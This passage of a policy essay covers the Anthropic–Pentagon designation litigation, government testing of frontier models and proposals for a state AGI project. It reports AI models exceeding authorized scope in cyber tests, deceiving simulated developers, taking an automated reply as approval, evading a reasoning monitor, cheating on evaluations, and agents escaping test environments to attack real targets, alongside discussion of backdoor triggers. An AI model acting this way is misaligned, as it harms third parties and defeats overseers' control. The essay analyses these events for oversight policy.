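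The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version of Claude. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model on realistic tasks and had not shown that its tests would miss such a fault. The government may have had a better argument than the one it made. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a rare trigger, and a few hundred ordinary test cases would probably not include that trigger. But any supplier could do this. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, so its distrust of the company was all that distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers.

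Lin did not rule on whether Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon, and she had no need to.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. The court reasoned that the company faced mainly financial harm, whereas a suspension would have judges managing how the military obtains vital technology during a war. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the hearing in May that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

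Both judges voted to uphold the designation on 25 September in case No. 26-1049, and Katsas wrote for the majority. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the result depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implies bad intent because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. Katsas held that it refers to how a supplier changes a product's function, whatever the motive, and that a company therefore manipulates its product when it trains a model not to perform certain tasks.

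Katsas found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He cited tasks Claude had refused for government users and the dispute over the overseas operation. He wrote that because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

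This differs from Lin's account, in which the two limits were purely contractual. Both accounts can be true if the majority meant that Anthropic could train such a limit into a later model, as any developer could.

The majority examined the technical evidence less closely than Lin did. It asked whether Hegseth's worry was reasonable, and held that balancing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also took into account refusals that Anthropic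 had already fixed.

Judges have good reason to defer on such matters, because they cannot run field trials and a mistake could kill soldiers. But deference is most useful when an agency has applied its expertise to the question. Michael's memorandum contained no test results, and officials had already abandoned its main technical claim.

The two courts also disagreed about urgency. The majority excused the lack of advance notice because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, while Lin found no emergency that would justify skipping notice. American forces were using Claude to fight that war. The Pentagon might have had an urgent reason to settle its terms with Anthropic, but it is harder to see why it urgently needed to exclude a supplier whose product it would keep using for months.

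On the free speech question, the majority held that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that the company's public advocacy played no part in his decision. Lin had found the opposite on much the same facts.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

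Henderson's reading is better. The majority was right that FASCSA covers more than section 3252, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making nerve gas. If ordinary safety training counts as manipulation, the definition does not distinguish a company that announces a limit from one that conceals a fault. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary, but that requirement is a weak check with this much deference.

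Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Other agencies may still use Claude, and contractors may use it in business unrelated to the Pentagon.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. It also objected that the Secretary had bypassed the law's rules on notice and response, and that the court had ignored evidence of retaliation. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company warned that American businesses could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

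Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included retired military officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. The 17 former officials filed their brief on 20 October. They had served under presidents of both parties and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. As Vincent reports, they emphasised that only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges to these designations, so its ruling applies nationwide.

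The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That position is hard to defend because two federal courts have disagreed about the same events. Full courts rarely grant rehearings, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full D.C. Circuit to grant this one because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided when he wrote on 20 November.

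### Could the Defense Production Act remove safeguards?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court had to rule on it. The Act mainly lets the government make a company accept a defence contract and fill it ahead of other orders. Whether the government could use that power to remove a model's safeguards depends on the kind of safeguard.

A limit in the contract is easier for the government to override. The government would order the Claude model it already uses, without the ban on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic would not have to build anything new. Anthropic might still object. The regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and the company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for military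 customers, so its terms were negotiable.

A limit in the model's training is much harder to remove. Anthropic would have to retrain Claude to do things it now declines to do, and the regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, which arguably includes a model without safeguards. The company could also argue that the Constitution protects its choices about what its model will say. That objection would remain even if officials rewrote the regulations.

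Responsibility would be clearer under a compulsory order than under the designation, because an official would have to openly order a particular product against its maker's advice. But the Act does not require the official to estimate the risk first, and engineers forced to retrain a model may not do it well.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. Within hours of his announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. ASIS International's *Legal Report* says Altman also committed OpenAI to building technical safeguards. He said the agreement reflected two principles close to Anthropic's: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force.

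In an internal memo published by a news site, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". His own company's limits were hardly stronger in practice, since they depended on the Pentagon keeping its word about uses that Anthropic could not see. OpenAI's approach could give more protection if its safeguards work, because software can block a request that a contract only forbids. The important difference is who decides whether a use is allowed. Anthropic's terms forbade the two uses even if Congress or the Pentagon allowed them, while a principle in a contract that also permits any lawful use may stop applying when the law or the policy changes.

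Google and xAI supply models to GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon first pressed Anthropic to accept the clause. In May, eight companies signed agreements for classified work. The January memorandum requires the clause in all such contracts, so these companies have presumably accepted it in some form. Few of their terms are public, and some companies may have negotiated exceptions or promises of human oversight.

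Their acceptance is weak evidence of reliability. A company may sign because its tests went well, or because it wants the contract and expects the Pentagon to do the testing. The contract provisions of NSPM-11 add to the pressure to sign.

Accepting the clause may not protect these companies either. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, OpenAI's technical safeguards also manipulate a product's function, and do so more directly than Anthropic's contract did. If a safeguard blocks a lawful military request, the Pentagon could treat the company that built it as a supply-chain risk.

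## Government testing of frontier models for security reasons

While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic for restricting how its models could be used, other American officials were worried about the capabilities of one of those models. In spring 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in existing software, which could help an attacker break into sensitive computer systems. According to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, spoke of companies releasing "cyber weapons". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) names Mythos as one reason the administration, which had promised to dismantle barriers to AI, began asking to examine frontier models before their release.

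Fear of attack led to more assessment of frontier models. But the American tests are voluntary and cover few kinds of danger, and the government keeps most of the results to itself.

### Two institutes without a veto

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British institute, part of the science ministry, became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told agencies to write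 "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Both institutes measure what a model can do, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also red-team the model, attacking its safeguards as an enemy would. Developers give the institutes access under voluntary agreements, often before release. AISI lists collaborations with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

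This testing can find security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a program that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. The testers found two flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. When they combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using.

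Neither institute can stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model, so an AI company that dislikes a test result can ignore it and refuse access next time. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot close a plant either, but it has a legal right to documents. The Energy Department now disputes how far that right extends.

The American centre also has a small budget and unstable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report in La Nación. In April the White House pushed out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

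### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from industry figures, including his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

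*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model has reached that level, but must first consult several other officials.

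The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get early access so they can repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, before attackers find them.

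The text does not require anyone to repair flaws, though Klare describes the result as an independent review that allows developers to do so before public release. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The text also rules out using the testing section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. An official who finds a model alarming can therefore ask the company to delay its release, but cannot order it to.

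Companies may still feel pressure to comply with a government request, because the government buys their products, helps choose who gets early access, and has just shown with Anthropic what it can do to a supplier it distrusts. Analysts quoted in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* thought companies might change their release plans if they feared security officials would consider a model risky.

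Choosing the NSA has advantages, since few organisations know more about hacking. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it could have a use for a model that would be dangerous in criminals' hands. The order leaves safeguards on the government's use of a model to the framework, whose text is not public.

### A framework that stayed secret

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests assess the models' ability to hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems during tests. The framework was still unpublished in September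 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The White House was also working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on 5 August that lawmakers were criticising an "ad-hoc" strategy, while the companies proposed ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. The contracts probably make companies more cooperative, but a private agreement between the government and its suppliers could as easily protect the companies' sales as the public.

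The public lost its main American source of test results soon after Trump signed the order. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to the Hindustan Times article. CAISI kept testing models internally. In July, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models in hacking ability. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its own reports.

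### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

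An outside auditor could see much more of a company than a government tester with 30 days' access to one model. But the company hires the auditor, and the White House has not explained how it will check whether anyone keeps the promises. In La Nación's report, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what government testing is for if companies are also supposed to arrange their own testing. The government could use its testing to check the auditors, though a centre with $10 million a year could not check many.

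On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Michael. Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The Force's charter also covers how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

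No findings from the Force were public by early December. The White House said in November that Trump had formally established it and had asked his council of technology advisers for a separate report on risks. Sacks, who has warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation, sits on that council. Michael runs the board that can waive the Pentagon's tests, and he wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic. Neither man is an independent reviewer, though both may give sound advice. Clayton summarized the problem by saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

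Agencies have produced more concrete work than the Force. On 16 October the American centre, the NSA and CISA (the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test powerful agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the practices cover agents that take significant actions without being instructed to. Companies should limit an agent's network access, test their shutdown procedures, and resume work after an incident only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This last practice comes close to formal risk acceptance, but it applies to company leaders, who are not obliged to follow it.

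### What the British institute found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example of what a state tester can add. The institute tested the model before its public release, which began in early September, and published a full report on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the method and the results.

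The institute gave Astra and two older OpenAI models a security test inside a simulation, so their actions could not reach real systems. It checked whether they attacked simulated targets outside the test's scope. In particular, it looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The models ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate software meant to block such activity.

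GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. During its attacks, Astra deceived simulated software developers, in part by using false identities. The difference between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models had the same number of runs, the percentages imply at least 48 runs each, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If the runs were also independent, two equally prone models would show a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

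The 29.2% figure is harder to interpret outside the simulation. When the institute rewrote the instructions to make the permitted targets explicit, Astra still carried out complete attacks, but only occasionally, so some of the original attacks may have come from unclear wording. Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a human. A human supervisor could have refused, but companies increasingly run agents without anyone watching each step.

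The institute thinks the main limitation of its test is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. The result could be too high if the model attacks freely because it thinks nothing is real, or too low if it behaves well because it suspects a test. Reading the model's reasoning helps to distinguish these cases. But Forkast reports that when Astra is prompted to evade oversight, a monitor that reads only its reasoning catches less than 11% of its misbehaviour, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor.

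OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* had reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model, describing it as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary programming and worse in a security test that gives it a reason to attack. OpenAI's sample was much larger, and the company did warn that awareness of being tested limits what its results show. But customers who planned to use Astra for security work and had only OpenAI's summary would have missed the finding most relevant to them.

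The evaluation did not prevent the release, and OpenAI broke no rule by going ahead. The institute also noted that the company's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

Testing carries its own dangers. In the summer of 2026, AISI discovered that some agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, published an account and changed its security. A state body that tests models with their safeguards removed needs the same outside scrutiny as the companies it tests, and AISI's published account made some of that scrutiny possible.

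On 1 December the institute reported a later evaluation, aimed more at defenders, in which Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time for Astra as 42.6 hours and the cost as $429. The network had no human defenders, some standard protections were off, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

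These figures also suggest that 30 days of access can be enough for some tests. About 17 runs of 42.6 hours would fit in that time even if testers ran them one after another, and they can run many at once. People need much longer to design a new scenario and read what the agents did.

### Risks that a security test leaves out

When the British institute changed its name in 2025, the government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its research remains wider than the new name suggests. It has studied how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and how much they flatter users. It also ran a pilot study of AI and productivity at work.

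The American changes went further. The centre's main tasks are cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and threats from foreign AI. Oduro (2025) argues in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that bias and discrimination had already received too little attention under President Biden, and that the new mission made industry the centre's main partner. In October 2024, around 40 researchers working with NIST found 139 ways round the safeguards of several AI systems, in tests that included misinformation, leaks of private data and emotional dependence. NIST never published the finished report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*).

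| Risk | British institute | American centre | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Tests | Tests | Not covered |
| Agents acting without instruction | Tests | Guidance for companies | Not covered |
| Persuasion and flattery | Studies | Not a main task | Not covered |
| Bias and discrimination | Outside its focus | Not a main task | Not covered |

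A security agency with a limited budget can't test for everything, and it can reasonably start with dangers that could kill many people. Other bodies can study whether a model treats job applicants fairly, often without early access to the model, because that harm usually builds up over years of use. But if nobody does this work, a model can pass every government test and still do widespread harm.

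The order's focus on how well a model can hack is too narrow even for security, because a safety assessment also has to measure how likely the model is to hack something without being told to. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ in both respects, and a benchmark of skill alone would have missed the behaviour that AISI found. Sayash Kapoor, an AI evaluation researcher quoted in La Nación's report, points out that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, and that testers have to examine every step an agent takes as well as the final result.

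These tests do not show how a model will perform inside a weapon or targeting system. The military's own testers are responsible for assessing that.

### Checking a classified test

The White House has said little publicly to defend its secrecy. When asked in June why CAISI's reports had stopped, a spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. In November the White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI.

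There are better reasons to keep testing confidential. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals, and companies will not hand over unreleased models unless the government protects their trade secrets, which is why the order requires confidentiality. Published test questions also lose their value, because developers may train later models on them. To prevent this, Scale AI kept the questions private for a chemistry test it made with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

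These reasons for withholding questions and attack methods do not apply to every result. AISI reports how often a model succeeded, what protections were missing and where its own setup went wrong, without giving instructions for an attack. The Scale test likewise has secret questions and published scores.

Outside checking matters because such evaluations often go wrong. AISI has found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and it has shown that a model's measured skill depends on how much computing power testers allow it. The NSA's classified benchmark could have the same faults. Cleared staff might find them, but independent researchers could not, and a developer may see only the part of its assessment that officials choose to share. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that such judgements should rest on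 verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to change a finding, as Macmillan's government did when it replaced Penney's report with a milder account. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the American centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people expect this to bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Without published reports, outsiders could not tell which had happened.

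The government could protect its methods and still publish a short record for each covered model, giving the date of the test, whether the model passed the threshold, and whether the company released it against advice. It already expects something similar from industry, since the October practices recommend that companies share incident details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

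## A government-run AGI project compared with commercial laboratories

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to release GPT-6 Astra. Some writers expect or want the government to run the most advanced AI development itself, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for an American programme to build AGI. The head of such a project could stop it with one order, but the same government would build the model, judge its safety and decide how much danger a rival posed.

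### Proposals for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the best-known account of a government-run AGI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is mainly a forecast that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, after AI has badly frightened officials. He expects AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture through defence contracts, much as Boeing works for the Pentagon. The government would not have to nationalize the companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay for the computers, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials.

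Aschenbrenner's main reasons for favoring a government project are that private companies cannot keep Chinese spies out, that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon, and that competing start-ups will not slow down together when safety requires it. He imagines a project whose alignment measurements have become ambiguous. Its leaders could delay the next training run by three months to learn more, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner wants a serious chain of command to make that choice. He does not explain who would have to see the measurements or formally accept the risk, and he admits that he is not confident a government project would handle it well.

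In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, made a government-run AGI project the first of its 32 recommendations, by MeriTalk's count. The recommendation, as quoted in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The freelance journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission had "threadbare evidence" for such a race. Because the recommendation makes speed the programme's purpose, the programme would take needless risks if there is no race. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating the industry, but Congress has not created the programme.

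The state could also take control gradually. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Cheng and Katzke's 2024 paper *Soft Nationalization*, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points to defence contracts and public-private partnerships as alternatives to a single project. Events in 2026 look most like this gradual route. The Pentagon has imposed contract terms and excluded a supplier, and security agencies now ask to test models before release. Each step may be reasonable, but nobody has to assess their combined effect, which was also the problem with the fuel cartridges at Windscale.

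In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. He estimates that by 2030 a leading training run might need five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could afford. The partners would begin with a pilot, expand if it worked, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Members would join to get the best chips. Allies could check one another, and the pilot would give them a point to stop and assess the risks. However, Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and an official who believed a rival was months away would probably skip the pilot.

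### The Genesis Mission

The closest existing programme to a government-run AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created on 24 November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but the mission aims to speed up science, not to build AGI. The Energy Department must connect its supercomputers, data and robotic laboratories into one platform, train scientific models on it and use AI agents to test hypotheses.

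The order gave the energy secretary a series of deadlines:

| Days after the order | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 | List at least 20 national challenges in science and technology |
| 90 | Identify the available computing, storage and networks |
| 120 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | Review laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
| 270 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

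The order's last deadline fell on 21 August 2026, but it depended on available funding. The order sets strict rules on secrecy, cybersecurity, suppliers and the vetting of users, but it does not require anyone to assess how the models or agents might cause unintended harm. The secretary's annual report must cover six subjects, including scientific results and partnerships, but accidents and risks are not among them. Officials under time pressure would therefore have no AI safety review to waive, although the laboratories' ordinary safety rules still apply to experiments.

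The gap matters most in biology, where AI and automated laboratories could make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, note that the government had withdrawn its 2024 policy on such research and not finished the replacement when the Mission began. They see the Mission as a chance to complete that work. It would have been safer to finish the policy first, since an automated laboratory can run many experiments while officials draft the rules.

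By October the Mission had a first-year portfolio of 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Its director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of the United States' trillion-dollar annual research spending within a decade (MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*). The Department is also developing a model called Genesis-Science-1 with the company Arcee. It will publish the model's weights (Bennet, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Anyone will then be able to copy and modify the model, and the Department will not be able to recall it, so any safety assessment has to come before publication.

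So far, money has limited the Mission more than time. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion and that companies have contributed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Both houses of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion budget request for the Department's AI and quantum office. Gil calls the Mission a "decade-long endeavor", so it is a poor guide to how a crash programme would treat safety, but it suggests that a state AGI project would depend heavily on the companies' models and computers.

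### How the laboratories behaved in 2026

Competition pushes companies to weaken their safety commitments, much as rivalry with other states pushes governments to. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for when more capable models need stronger safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge was already weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it, as Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out in 2025.

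Anthropic weakened its own standard in a published policy, so customers and critics could see the change and object. A state project could make the same change in a classified annex, where the public would not see it.

OpenAI stopped work several times that year. In July its agents escaped from a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that was preparing its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Six days after lifting the hold, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

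On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked the pause to agents probing US government websites. Later that month Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

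Other companies also paused or delayed work. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

These decisions delayed the companies in a competitive market, and no regulator forced them. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company's own assessors can prevail, because OpenAI acted on a test before any customer had the model. The training pauses are weaker evidence, because OpenAI began them after its agents had got out and decided for itself when to end the August pause. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not stop OpenAI from developing the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had by 1 December.

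### Pressure, secrecy and the power to stop

A state project would face pressure from a rival country and a president's deadline instead of from investors and competitors. Anthropic's reasoning about a competing company could easily be applied to China. Waiting should be easier for the state because it can afford to lose a year's income. But the evidence for a claim that China is three months ahead may be secret, whereas outsiders can see a competitor's products. A claim about national survival is also harder to reject than one about market share.

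The best safety argument for a centralized state project is that the president could stop every team at once. OpenAI's pauses did not bind its competitors, so each laboratory that stops risks losing ground to those that continue. But a president determined to continue could overrule everyone in the project, while no chief executive can overrule the whole industry. Company boards have not been a dependable check either. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

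Secrecy limits who can find mistakes in a state project. Cleared inspectors and congressional committees could examine it and demand documents that a company would refuse to show a journalist. But a commercial model also has users, academics and competitors looking for its faults. Forethought argues that competitors have the skill and the motive to expose one another's faults, and that a single project would remove those competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026), but they can withdraw the offer.

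People harmed by a company's AI can sue the company. Suing the federal government would be harder, because the law that allows such claims excludes many decisions involving policy judgement, and accepting a risk for national security would often qualify. Contractors also have some protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved it in reasonably precise terms, the product matched it, and the supplier warned the government of any danger that only the supplier knew about. The last condition gives contractors a good reason to put their safety findings in writing.

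An employee who objects can leave a company and talk to the press, though they might lose unvested shares and face a dispute over confidentiality. Disclosing the same kind of details about a classified project could be a crime. American law protects employees of government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety through approved channels. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this is enough, because experts disagree so widely about AI that an employee might be unable to prove a specific danger. She would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

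The state has a clear advantage in physical and computer security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to protect model weights from the most capable states without government help. Good security also makes a pause more useful, since pausing does little if another country has already stolen the model. But the government could protect several companies' data centres, as Forethought suggests, and a single national project might attract heavier attacks.

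The state would find it harder to recruit researchers than commercial laboratories do. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. American clearances normally require citizenship, and many leading AI researchers are foreign. A joint venture could keep paying company salaries, but it would still lose people who cannot get clearance or will not accept these conditions. Some of them would be safety researchers.

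### Why competing teams cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed. Each of n teams has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

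A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

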